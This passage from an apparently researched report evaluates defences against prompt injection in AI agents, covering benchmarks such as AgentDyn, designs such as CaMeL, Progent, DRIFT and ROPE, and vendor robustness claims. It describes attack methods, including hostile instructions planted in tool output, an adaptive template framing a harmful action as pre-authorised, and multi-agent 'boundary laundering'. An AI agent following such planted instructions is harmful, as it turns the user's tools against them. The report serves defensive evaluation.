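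A false-positive rate of 14.3% on ordinary text would still cause at least one false alarm in about 95% of tasks with 20 items, if those items resembled the test's texts. That estimate may be too high, because some of the texts come from a safety benchmark rather than from the inboxes and web pages that agents read. Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may also lack harmless text from specialised fields such as medicine and finance.

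A measured false-positive rate may not hold in later tests. Lakera Guard's rate was 12.4% on NotInject in 2024, but 58.5% on the 113 harmless prompts that Li, Yu and colleagues used in their 2026 study of surface heuristics. The difference may be due to the prompts, the threshold or the product, so reports should state all three alongside the rate.

*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) generates test texts for a particular application to find both missed attacks and false alarms. Context matters because the same sentence can be normal in one place and hostile in another. For example, a request to reset a password belongs in a support manual but not in a hotel review.

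### When the agent needs outside instructions

NotInject's texts contain suspicious words, but no agent has to act on them. AgentDyn, released in February 2026, tests whether a defence lets an agent follow the outside instructions its task depends on. Li, Wen and colleagues built it on AgentDojo's software after making three criticisms of earlier benchmarks.

One objection is that benchmark tasks are too predictable. An agent told to pay a bill in a named file can plan to open the file and make the payment before it reads anything, and only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan can therefore look both safe and useful on these tasks.

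Earlier benchmarks also contain hardly any helpful instructions from third parties. Most instructions on real websites are harmless, such as a request to log in before paying. If every third-party instruction in a test is hostile, a defence can ignore them all without making the agent less useful in that test.

The third complaint is that the tasks are too simple. An AgentDojo task takes 3.5 steps on average, involves 1.4 applications and gives the agent about 20 tools. In AgentDyn the averages are 7.1 steps, 3.2 applications and 33 tools.

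AgentDyn has 20 user tasks in each of three settings: shopping, GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and daily life. Pairing them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. Every task has at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow to finish. In one example, the shop requires a one-time code to complete a purchase, and the agent has to fetch it from the user's inbox. Attack text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an advertising banner on a web page.

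#### Ten defences

These results use a fixed attack template from AgentDojo. Every row uses GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
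| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B (trained model) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter (system-level) | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL (system-level) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent (system-level) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (system-level) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

ProtectAI's prevention rate is over 99%, but the agent it protects completes none of the 60 clean tasks. With PIGuard, the agent completes six. Li and Liu designed this filter to reduce over-defence, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published it under its current name in *PIGuard*. Training it to tolerate suspicious words evidently did not enable it to distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

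PromptGuard 2 rarely interferes when there is no attack. But when it detects one, it discards the tool's entire output, including whatever the agent needed, and utility drops to 20.8%. Someone who buys an advertisement on a page could therefore stop the agent from reading that page by including text that the filter recognises as an attack.

Tool Filter decides at the start which tools a task needs and removes the rest, so the agent lacks the tools for steps it could not have foreseen. CaMeL also fixes its plan in advance and completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested. *ActGov* (2026) explains why policy-based defences struggle here: the agent often has to learn from outside content where to send something, and the same content contains hostile instructions.

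Li and colleagues consider Meta SecAlign the most promising of the ten, and note that it improves utility over Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was made from. But Llama completed only 10% of clean tasks, and training against injections is unlikely to explain the rise from 6 completed tasks to 33. The two models may instead differ in how well they handle the test's tool calls. Llama's attack success rate of 11.9% is also hard to interpret, because an agent that completes so few tasks may fail at the attacker's goal too. Meta SecAlign's rate of 9.0% was measured against a fixed-template attack, the kind it resists best.

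The finding that prompt-level defences only slightly reduce the attack success rate doesn't hold for every model. With Spotlighting, the rate fell from 11.9% to 3.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with almost no loss of utility, but rose from 11.9% to 14.9% on Llama.

#### How far the results apply

AgentDyn is designed to penalise defences that block a lot. Every task depends on a helpful instruction, so a defence that removes such instructions fails them all, whereas in AgentDojo it would fail very few. Most people's work probably depends on such instructions more often than AgentDojo's tasks do and less often than AgentDyn's. AgentDyn has only 60 tasks, so each is worth 1.7 points. Prompt Sandwiching's apparent gain of ten points in clean utility therefore amounts to six tasks and could be chance.

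Some of the "helpful" instructions in AgentDyn are also ones a cautious person might refuse. In one, a friend's email recommends a site that offers discount coupons to anyone who enters the email address of their shopping account. In another, a friend sends her username and password and asks for a light bulb. Many security teams would want a defence to block both, but blocking either would lower its utility score.

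Li and colleagues accept that their attacks are weak against recent models. Without a defence, the same template succeeded only 0.9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% on GPT-5 mini. On models like these, the work lost to a defence can matter much more than the attacks it prevents. Adding PIGuard to Sonnet 4.5 reduced clean utility from 71.7% to 13.3%, but could have lowered the template's success rate by at most 0.9 points.

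Papers on newer defences report much better results. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports a utility of 75.0% and an ASR of zero on AgentDyn for a defence developed elsewhere and transferred to it. The 75.0% is good evidence against over-defence, because utility should have fallen sharply if the defence had merely learned to ignore outside instructions. The ASR of zero is less informative without the undefended rate for the same model, because that rate can differ widely between models. In *SecureGARD*'s tests on AgentDyn, undefended agents had an ASR of 50.0% with GPT-4o-mini but only 2.2% with another model.

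### Damage to the model's other abilities

Agent benchmarks measure performance only on the tasks they contain. A filter leaves the underlying model unchanged, but retraining the model to resist injections may also make it worse at other tasks, such as translation or arithmetic. Jia and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test a defended model's general usefulness as well as its resistance to attacks.

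Jia and colleagues' main examples are StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of retraining a model to separate instructions from data. In the original evaluations, a language model compared answers from the defended and undefended models with those from an older OpenAI model. Both versions won about equally often. Jia and colleagues point out that two models can have similar win rates against a weak opponent even if one has become worse or both are poor.

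They compared the two defended models directly with the original Llama 3 8B, and also scored all three against known correct answers. One benchmark has 700 prompts covering seven language tasks, such as summarising and detecting spam, and the other has 200 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Wins against the original | Score, language tasks | Score, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | – | 0.65 | 0.45 |
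| With StruQ | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| With SecAlign | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

SecAlign scored about a quarter lower than the original on each benchmark. The ten-point drops on multiple choice are less certain because the test had only 200 questions, but both methods scored lower than the original on all three measures.

A defence can also leave an agent useful but fail to stop attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini to prioritise instructions from more trusted sources. The model scored 0.71 and 0.73 for usefulness on the two benchmarks, but a hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 at making it perform the attacker's task. A developer could make either defence look successful by publishing only its better result.

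These were text tasks without tools, so the losses do not directly predict how many agent tasks would be lost. They show that comparing a defended model with the original on work unrelated to security can reveal damage that is not visible in a win rate against a third model.

### What happens after a block

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defence does next. If it stops the run, the user loses the task but knows it. If it deletes the flagged item and continues, the agent may finish without a document it needed, and the user may never know. If it asks the user, the task can still succeed, but only after the user reads and answers the question.

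*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that utility under attack matters less than clean utility, because attacks are rare and an agent can stop and report one. That is reasonable if most alarms are real and attackers gain nothing from stopping the agent. But at 1% precision, 99% of the stopped runs would be harmless, and a competitor or vandal might only want to shut the agent down.

Asking the user about flagged items leaves a person to judge which ones are attacks. Suppose an agent handles 50 tasks a day with 20 items each, and uses the filter with a 1% false-positive rate. The user would get about ten questions a day. If 1 item in 10,000 is an attack, a real attack would come up about every ten days, after roughly 100 false alarms. Axelsson cites research on power stations and other plants in the 2000 version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.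 It suggests that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

If the user wrongly approves 30% of the attacks the filter catches, the defence blocks 69% of attacks (99% × 70%). A test that counts every question to the user as a successful block would put the figure at 99%. The evaluator could run the test twice, once with a simulated user who approves everything and once with one who refuses everything, and publish both results along with the number of questions per task. The block rate for an attentive user should lie between the two.

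In AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, for example before requesting a one-time code, so Li and colleagues instructed them to complete all tasks without asking. This makes the runs comparable, but the results don't apply to products whose agents do ask.

A defence can also tell the agent when it blocks an action, so that the agent can try another way. *Environment Steering* (2026) tests this kind of feedback in a system that controls where data may flow, and reports that the system improves both utility and safety in nearly all its tests. The tests on AgentDyn used only the fixed attack template.

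Screening takes time even when it raises no alarm. In Li and Liu's tests, InjecGuard needed about 15 milliseconds per text and GPT-4o about 7.9 seconds. At those speeds, checking 20 items one after another would take about 0.3 seconds with InjecGuard and more than two and a half minutes with GPT-4o. These are 2024 speeds, but a defence that calls a large model for every item will always add a delay that clean utility doesn't measure.

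### Whether lost usefulness is a fair price

A bank or a hospital could reply that it would gladly give up a third of an agent's usefulness to prevent one disastrous transfer or leak. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. If attacks are rare, a defence is worth having when:

q × (ASR without − ASR with) × D > (clean utility without − clean utility with) × V

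Here q is the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, D is the damage from a successful attack, and V is the value of a completed task.

In AgentDyn, DRIFT on GPT-4o lowered the ASR by 37.0 points and clean utility by 23.3 points. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, DRIFT is worth using when the harm from a successful attack exceeds the value of about 630 completed tasks. An attack on a bank's payment agent could easily do that much harm. For PIGuard on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure would be about 65,000 tasks even if it stopped every attack in the test. Stronger attackers would change both results, since they raise the ASR with and without the defence.

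Researchers often combine the two measures in a simpler way. *EvoSafeHarness* subtracts the ASR from utility. On AgentDyn, this gives 15.5 points to undefended GPT-4o, 29.2 to DRIFT and 8.3 to PIGuard. The subtraction treats a point of lost utility and a point of ASR as equally bad, which would suit few banks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which searches automatically for better defences, instead rejects candidates that fail a utility requirement. A hospital could likewise decide how much work the agent must complete, then choose the safest defence that allows it.

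Even where the risk is high, a defence can block too much work to be worth using. If a defended agent completes none of its tasks, as with CaMeL on AgentDyn, a bank would be just as safe without the agent and would save the cost of running it. Lost work can also be dangerous, for example when a filter deletes a warning about a patient's allergy. Staff who find that an agent keeps failing may switch off the defence or go back to a tool without one.

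Strict blocking is easier to justify for some actions than for others. A developer could set a low blocking threshold for payments and a higher one for news summaries, then publish the detection rate, false-positive rate and clean utility for each.

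## Defences that claim zero successes by design

The developers of some system-level defences claim that a certain kind of attack can't succeed, however the attacker words it, because outside text never determines certain decisions.

A guarantee that a defence prevents a particular harm is a different kind of claim from a measured rate. A filter that stops 1,000 attacks out of 1,000 could still have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 0.3%. A guarantee is deduced from the defence's design, so trials can refute it but can't prove it. If the assumptions are true and the code is correct, the harm it covers can't happen, however many attacks are attempted. The guarantee doesn't cover other harms, and it may fail completely if an assumption is false.

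This approach is modelled on the solution to SQL injection. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that developers solved that problem by setting the structure of the database command before inserting the user's text, not by getting better at recognising hostile input. The database could then only treat the text as data. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so for agents, software outside the model has to separate them.

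### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, released in 2025 by a team that included two of AgentDojo's developers, is the best-known example. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email a summary to a colleague, Priya. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe a design that would handle the request like this:

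1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised, and emails the summary to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it can't call tools.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and which other values it depends on. The summary therefore keeps a label showing that it came from the notes.
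4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against security rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

If the notes contain an attacker's instruction to forward them to an outside address, the second model may follow it and write something odd in the summary. But the program has no step that emails the outside address, and nothing in the notes can add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, which means that the agent makes only tool calls that follow a plan based on trusted information.

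The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which it may not be if the user has pasted in text from a stranger. The tool descriptions must also be trustworthy, because the planning model reads them, and the labels and the interpreter must be correct.

#### What CaMeL leaves out

The attacker can still make the summary false. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude harm done through text alone, so Priya could receive the wrong deadline without any breach of the guarantee.

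An attacker can also do harm through an action the plan permits. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan includes a payment, but the account number may come from a file the attacker has changed. Only the security rules can stop that payment, so CaMeL offers much less protection without them.

Outside content can also influence which part of a plan the agent follows. If the plan is to email the user's manager whenever the notes mention a missed deadline, an attacker can trigger that email by mentioning one in the notes.

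Finally, information can leak indirectly. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks, one of which relies on the attacker causing an error. Other researchers have found, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge, that the interpreter can label a value as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

### Fixed rules and model judgements

The defences Progent, DRIFT and ROPE also restrict what an agent can do, but they rely on models to different degrees. If a model that reads outside content helps decide what the agent may do, an attacker can try to manipulate that model, so the defence needs adaptive testing.

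| Defence | What a model decides | Does that model read outside content? | What fixed code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The plan | No | Runs the plan, tracks values and checks the rules |
| Progent | Which tool calls to allow, and later changes to that list | Only for the changes | Checks each call, and detects changes that add permissions |
| DRIFT | The plan, whether to allow departures from it, and which text to remove | Yes, when choosing text to remove | Removes the text the model has marked |
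| ROPE | Which sources may supply each sensitive value | No | Records where text came from and checks each value |

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed code to check every tool call against a policy made of rules such as "allow Slack messages only to Alice". The code blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works.

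Changes are necessary when the user leaves the action to outside content, as with a to-do list in an email. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a program called a solver checks whether a proposed policy P′ satisfies:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If a new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval.

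On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. In that test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the software approve every request for more permissions. This is a sensible worst case, but the 1.0% doesn't measure the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the approval step, which never refused a request. The 1.0% is an ordinary measured rate that depends partly on how well the model that updates the policy resisted the benchmark's fixed attacks.

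#### DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies more on models. Before the agent reads anything, a planner lists the expected tool calls and their details. If the agent departs from this plan, a validator generally allows calls that only read data, and a model checks whether other calls fit the user's request. A third component, the isolator, uses a model to find instructions in tool results that conflict with the request, and software then removes them.

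Li and colleagues added these components one at a time to an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and tested it on AgentDojo:

| Components | Clean utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but lowered clean utility by 20 points. Letting a model approve departures from the plan recovered 15 of those points but more than doubled the attack success rate. Adding the isolator brought the rate down again, but the isolator is a model that reads the attacker's text, so this reduction may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

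In Li and colleagues' own adaptive tests of DRIFT, the attack success rate rose only to about 2%. They wrote one attack by hand and optimised others on a few cases. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports larger increases in a later test, which used AutoDojo's automated search on tasks from AgentDyn. DRIFT's attack success rate rose from 3.2% to 7.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 7.1% to 28.5% on Qwen3-235B. ROPE is a rival defence, but two of its five developers also worked on DRIFT.

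#### ROPE

ROPE lets the agent change its plan but restricts where sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, may come from. Before deployment, developers list every tool that can change something or send data out, and identify each tool's sensitive values. For each task, a model called the router reads the user's request and selects the acceptable sources for each value. These can be the request itself, an authenticated sender whom the user named, or protected fields in the user's own records.

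Fixed code then checks that each proposed value appears in full in an accepted source. If the user asks the agent to send a file to the address in Lily's email, the code accepts an address from an email sent by Lily's verified account, but rejects one from a message that names her as the sender but did not come from that account.

Ma and colleagues prove that a field restricted in this way can never be filled with a value found only in text an attacker could write. The proof assumes that the platform correctly records who wrote what, that the user's protected records contain only trusted values, and that the list of tools and sensitive values is complete. Rewording an attack can't change the code's decision about a given value, because the code never interprets the attacker's text.

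Even so, 51 attacks succeeded in their tests with a fixed template, all of them outside the guarantee. In 23 cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which involved no tool call. In 21, it put harmful content in a message to someone the user had chosen, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by content that the attacker could change. A developer could remove all 51 from the test and report zero successes without making the proof less valid, but users would still be exposed to these attacks.

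The router reads only trusted text, so an attacker can't persuade it, but it can still make mistakes. When Ma and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini 3 Flash as the router, the number of rules the router loosened over 60 tasks rose from 2 to 67, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any default rule brought the attack success rate to zero for every router they tried. But with the three cheaper routers, clean utility was then only 15% to 18%, compared with 36.7% for Opus without that restriction. A model that reads only trusted input still needs testing on ordinary requests.

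### An outside test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues argued that defences of this kind had not yet faced the adaptive tests that had defeated many filters and prompt-level defences. They overstate this in their abstract, saying that all such defences had been tested only on fixed attacks. As they acknowledge later in the paper, Progent's developers had already run adaptive attacks on the model that updates the policy, and these succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

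In one proposed protocol, the attacker knows the policy and tries to optimise text against the deployed defence, forge the labels that show where data came from, trick the user into approving an action, and find indirect leaks. The tester reports the attack success rate, how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks for approval, and how much the defence slows it down.

Their own experiment covers a small part of this protocol. They tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings with all the attacker goals, and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack was a single hand-written template that presented the harmful action as already authorised, to get the policy model to permit it.

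| Setting | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent, fixed attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Both average attack success rates with Progent are within the developers' range of 0.5% to 4.2%, which came from tests with GPT-4o. But the workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. In banking and Slack, the other two settings, the average with the fixed attack was 6.4%. With the more successful attack text in each setting, the rate was 3.7% in banking and 10.8% in Slack.

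The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one on average, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think making the instruction sound harmless may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. They didn't search for better wording or try attacks that use only permitted actions. They work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, and their results haven't been peer-reviewed. The results are modest evidence that Progent works on a small model. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, AutoDojo's search gained nothing against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. But on the harder AgentDyn tasks, the search succeeded more than 12% of the time on two models, as Ma and colleagues report in the ROPE paper.

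In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent also reduced utility under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### When guaranteed agents work together

A guarantee that holds for each agent doesn't necessarily hold for a group of them. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, and one contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

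Neither of these agents changed its plan. But the coordinator copied the summary into its written request to a notification agent, and the summary still contained the planted instruction. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the attacker's text as a trusted instruction and added a step to email the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" and prove that it can happen in any such hierarchy with two or more agents and one untrusted source, provided the agents can freely pass on what they read.

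Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data values keep their labels when they pass between agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on MultiAgentDojo, their own version of AgentDojo, in which a coordinator shares the work among two to four other agents. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 cases, so the benchmark contains few attacks that could distinguish the two versions. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. The worked attack and the proof are better reasons to prefer multi-CaMeL than the 0.0% is.

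All these tests ran without security rules, so they cover control-flow integrity but not the misuse of data within a permitted plan. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the interpreter's errors in tracking untrusted conditions, which could let outside content into an instruction. The guarantee applies only to agents arranged in a hierarchy, not to agents that share a memory or message each other freely.

On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent separately lowered task success by 21.6 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, for a total drop of about 25 points. For the two strongest models, the total drop was about 14 points.

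### How to test a guarantee

Anyone who claims a guarantee should first state the protected property precisely enough for an outsider to recognise a violation. "No prompt injection can succeed" is too vague, whereas one confirmed violation would disprove the claim that "No outside text can add a tool call to the plan". The nine successful attacks on separately protected agents still leave a prevention rate of 99.8%, but they also show that the group as a whole had no guarantee.

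Testers need to attack both the rules and whatever writes them. For fixed code, this means looking for wrong labels, errors in comparing values, and tools missing from the list. If a model changes the rules after reading outside content, testers should run an adaptive search against that model. If a person approves the changes, testers should include misleading approval requests and report how often the person has to decide.

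The test should also include attacker goals that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as producing a false summary or sending a harmful link to a permitted recipient. Developers should report attacks that achieve these goals separately from violations of the guarantee, because a violation means that the code or an assumption is wrong, while a success outside the guarantee means that the user needs additional protection.

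Permissions in the test should match those a customer would grant. A developer could report zero successful attacks by forbidding every payment, but a customer who needs to pay bills would have to relax that rule. The developer should therefore measure both security and clean utility under the same settings, on tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads.

### Whether a guarantee is worth the cost

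Supporters of this approach argue that a limited guarantee is more useful than a high average prevention rate. An attacker who keeps trying will probably get past a filter that stops 99% of attacks, but rewording the attack doesn't help if the software can't send money to an account named only in a stranger's email. A company can also work out from the guarantee where it still needs other protection, which it can't do from an average.

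Li and colleagues object that fixed policies either miss attacks or block too much, because nobody can foresee everything a task will require. In their AgentDojo comparison on GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero but completed only 35.4% of user tasks under attack, compared with 48.3% for the undefended agent, and used about seven times as many tokens. The drop in completed tasks seems to be smaller with better models. Narisetty and colleagues cite the CaMeL developers' figures for OpenAI's o3, which completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

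The other objection is that the rules themselves may be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, that people make mistakes when they write them by hand, and that hostile tool results may lead an automatic update to relax them. Progent's solver catches any update that adds permissions, but someone still has to refuse the bad updates, and may tire of the requests as people do of a filter's false alarms.

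Better models may reduce the drawbacks of planning, but they can't remove the conflict that arises when the user wants a stranger's text to determine the action. In one of ROPE's tests, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment, as it would have blocked a payment to an attacker's account number in the same place. The company could keep the guarantee by storing approved payees in a protected record. If it lets the agent use whatever account number is on the bill, it gives up the guarantee for the value an attacker would most want to change.

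## Who runs the test and what the report must disclose

Outsiders can check a measured prevention rate only if the tester publishes the choices behind it, whereas they can check a guarantee by reading the proof and the code. Companies often test their own products, and news stories and blogs may then repeat the results without the details.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol

In October 2026, news sites reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct prompt injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. OpenAI published these figures in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a set of safety results released on 7 October. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* also reports that Luna, a cheaper model, scored 99.79% on direct injection and 95.80% on indirect injection. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) took the indirect score from a blog's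 analysis of OpenAI's report rather than the report itself.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for its most capable model, had described both tests a month earlier. In the direct test, the attacker is the user. Only the indirect test resembles the tax-document attack, so the direct test's 99.99% is irrelevant to a company that wants GPT-6 Sol to read its email.

The useful number is the 2.87% of queries on which GPT-6 Sol failed the indirect test. Cross instead treats the 2.86-point difference between the model's two scores as the opening that attackers get through. If the model had scored 97.13% on both tests, that difference would be zero, but the indirect attacks would succeed just as often. The 2.87% failure rate isn't the chance of a real breach either, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about similar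 figures for an earlier model.

#### One failure in 35 queries

OpenAI averages its score over queries to the model, so a failure rate of 2.87% means that about one query in 35 succeeded. If an attacker hijacked the agent in every scenario but needed 35 queries each time, the model would still score 97.1%. An attacker who succeeded immediately in a few scenarios and never in the others could produce the same score. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the developer publishes the number of queries per scenario and the share of scenarios in which at least one query succeeded.

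#### An attacker that also trains the model

The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red learned by competing with defender models, earning rewards for making them fail. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their tasks.

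GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios outside its training, while human testers succeeded in a small share of them. It also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an item to 50 cents. A score of 97.13% against an attacker this capable is stronger evidence than the same score against a fixed template.

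However, OpenAI has also used GPT-Red to train every production model released since GPT-5.3. A model could learn to resist GPT-Red's methods without becoming equally resistant to other attackers. For GPT-6 Astra, two outside tests can be compared with OpenAI's own. Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests, and the security company PromptArmor included it in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office work.

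| Test | Tester | ASR, GPT-5.6 Sol | ASR, GPT-6 Astra | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks, per query | OpenAI | 3.77% | 0.21% | 94% |
| Contest attacks, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% | 69% |
| Attacks on office tasks | PromptArmor | 33.3% | 7.6% | 77% |

In all three tests, Astra was much harder to hijack than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the reduction is largest in the test that uses OpenAI's training attacker, GPT-Red, and the different number of attempts doesn't seem to explain this. If queries were independent, OpenAI's rates would imply success within 15 attempts 44% of the time against Sol and 3% of the time against Astra. By this estimate, attacks in OpenAI's test succeeded more often against Sol than those in Gray Swan's test, but less often against Astra. One would expect this if the extra training had taught Astra to resist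 GPT-Red in particular, although the tests also used different tasks and perhaps different safeguards.

The in-house and outside tests rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. In Gray Swan's test, the success rates within 15 attempts were 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol, according to *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI's three rates are close together, so their order may mean little, but a buyer who saw only those rates would not learn that Luna might be by far the easiest of the three to hijack.

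In the October results, GPT-6 Luna failed on 4.20% of queries, while GPT-5.6 Luna had failed on 2.94%. Yet OpenAI wrote in September that both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had improved substantially on their predecessors. GPT-Red may have become a stronger attacker, or the scenarios may have changed. A developer can avoid this confusion by running the old and new models against the same attacks and reporting both scores.

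### How independent an outside test is

Gray Swan's test of Astra is more independent than OpenAI's own because Gray Swan supplied the attacks. But Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on the test, which used a version of the model with safeguards switched on, and OpenAI published the result in its own report. A developer that controls publication can leave out bad results, even if every result it publishes is accurate. The September system card includes a Gray Swan result for Astra but none for GPT-6 Sol, so a buyer of Sol, the cheaper model, will find only OpenAI's own test there.

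A test by a rival has the opposite problem, since the rival benefits if the product looks weak. Yet Anthropic's July report gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a lower attack success rate (ASR) on Gray Swan's benchmark than OpenAI itself later did, at 20.0% within 15 attempts compared with 27.0%. This is probably because the benchmark grew between the two reports, since Claude Opus 5 also did worse on the larger version.

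Readers should ask who chose the attacks, who ran the agent, who paid for the test, and who decided what to publish, because the label "third-party tested" may cover only one of these.

### A security company's benchmark

PromptArmor, which shares its name with the filter compared earlier, markets services for AI security and for managing risks from AI suppliers. Companies may want these services more if its benchmark results are more alarming.

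Its benchmark starts from GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and adds attacks based on incidents and weaknesses the company's own researchers found. In one type of task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. Attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time on average across the first 21 models. The current leaderboard has 22 models, with attack success rates from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5.

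PromptArmor presents high attack success rates as an advantage over other benchmarks, which it says rely on outdated attacks. That is a reasonable criticism of a test built on old templates. But a developer can also raise the success rate by keeping only the attacks that work. The result would be less representative of the average attack on an office, and outsiders can't tell how much selection took place unless they know how many candidate attacks the company rejected.

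The claim about Google's model shows why the underlying counts matter. PromptArmor says its benchmark is the only known one where attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. All 22 rates on the leaderboard are multiples of 1/210 after rounding, so Gemini's 2.4% is probably five successful attacks out of 210. The leaderboard is labelled "k=5". If that means each case was run five times, there were 42 cases, and all five successes could have come from one of them. If it means a case counts as hijacked when any of five attempts succeeds, there were 210 cases, and five were hijacked. The published margin of error of 2.2 points would be reasonable for 210 separate cases but is probably too small for 42.

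The margins of error are still useful because they show, for example, that the benchmark can't separate Astra (7.6%, plus or minus 3.8 points) from Claude Opus 5 (10.0%, plus or minus 4.2). PromptArmor benefits when readers are alarmed, so the low rate it reports for Gemini 4 Carbon is stronger evidence in Google's favour than the same rate would be in Google's own marketing.

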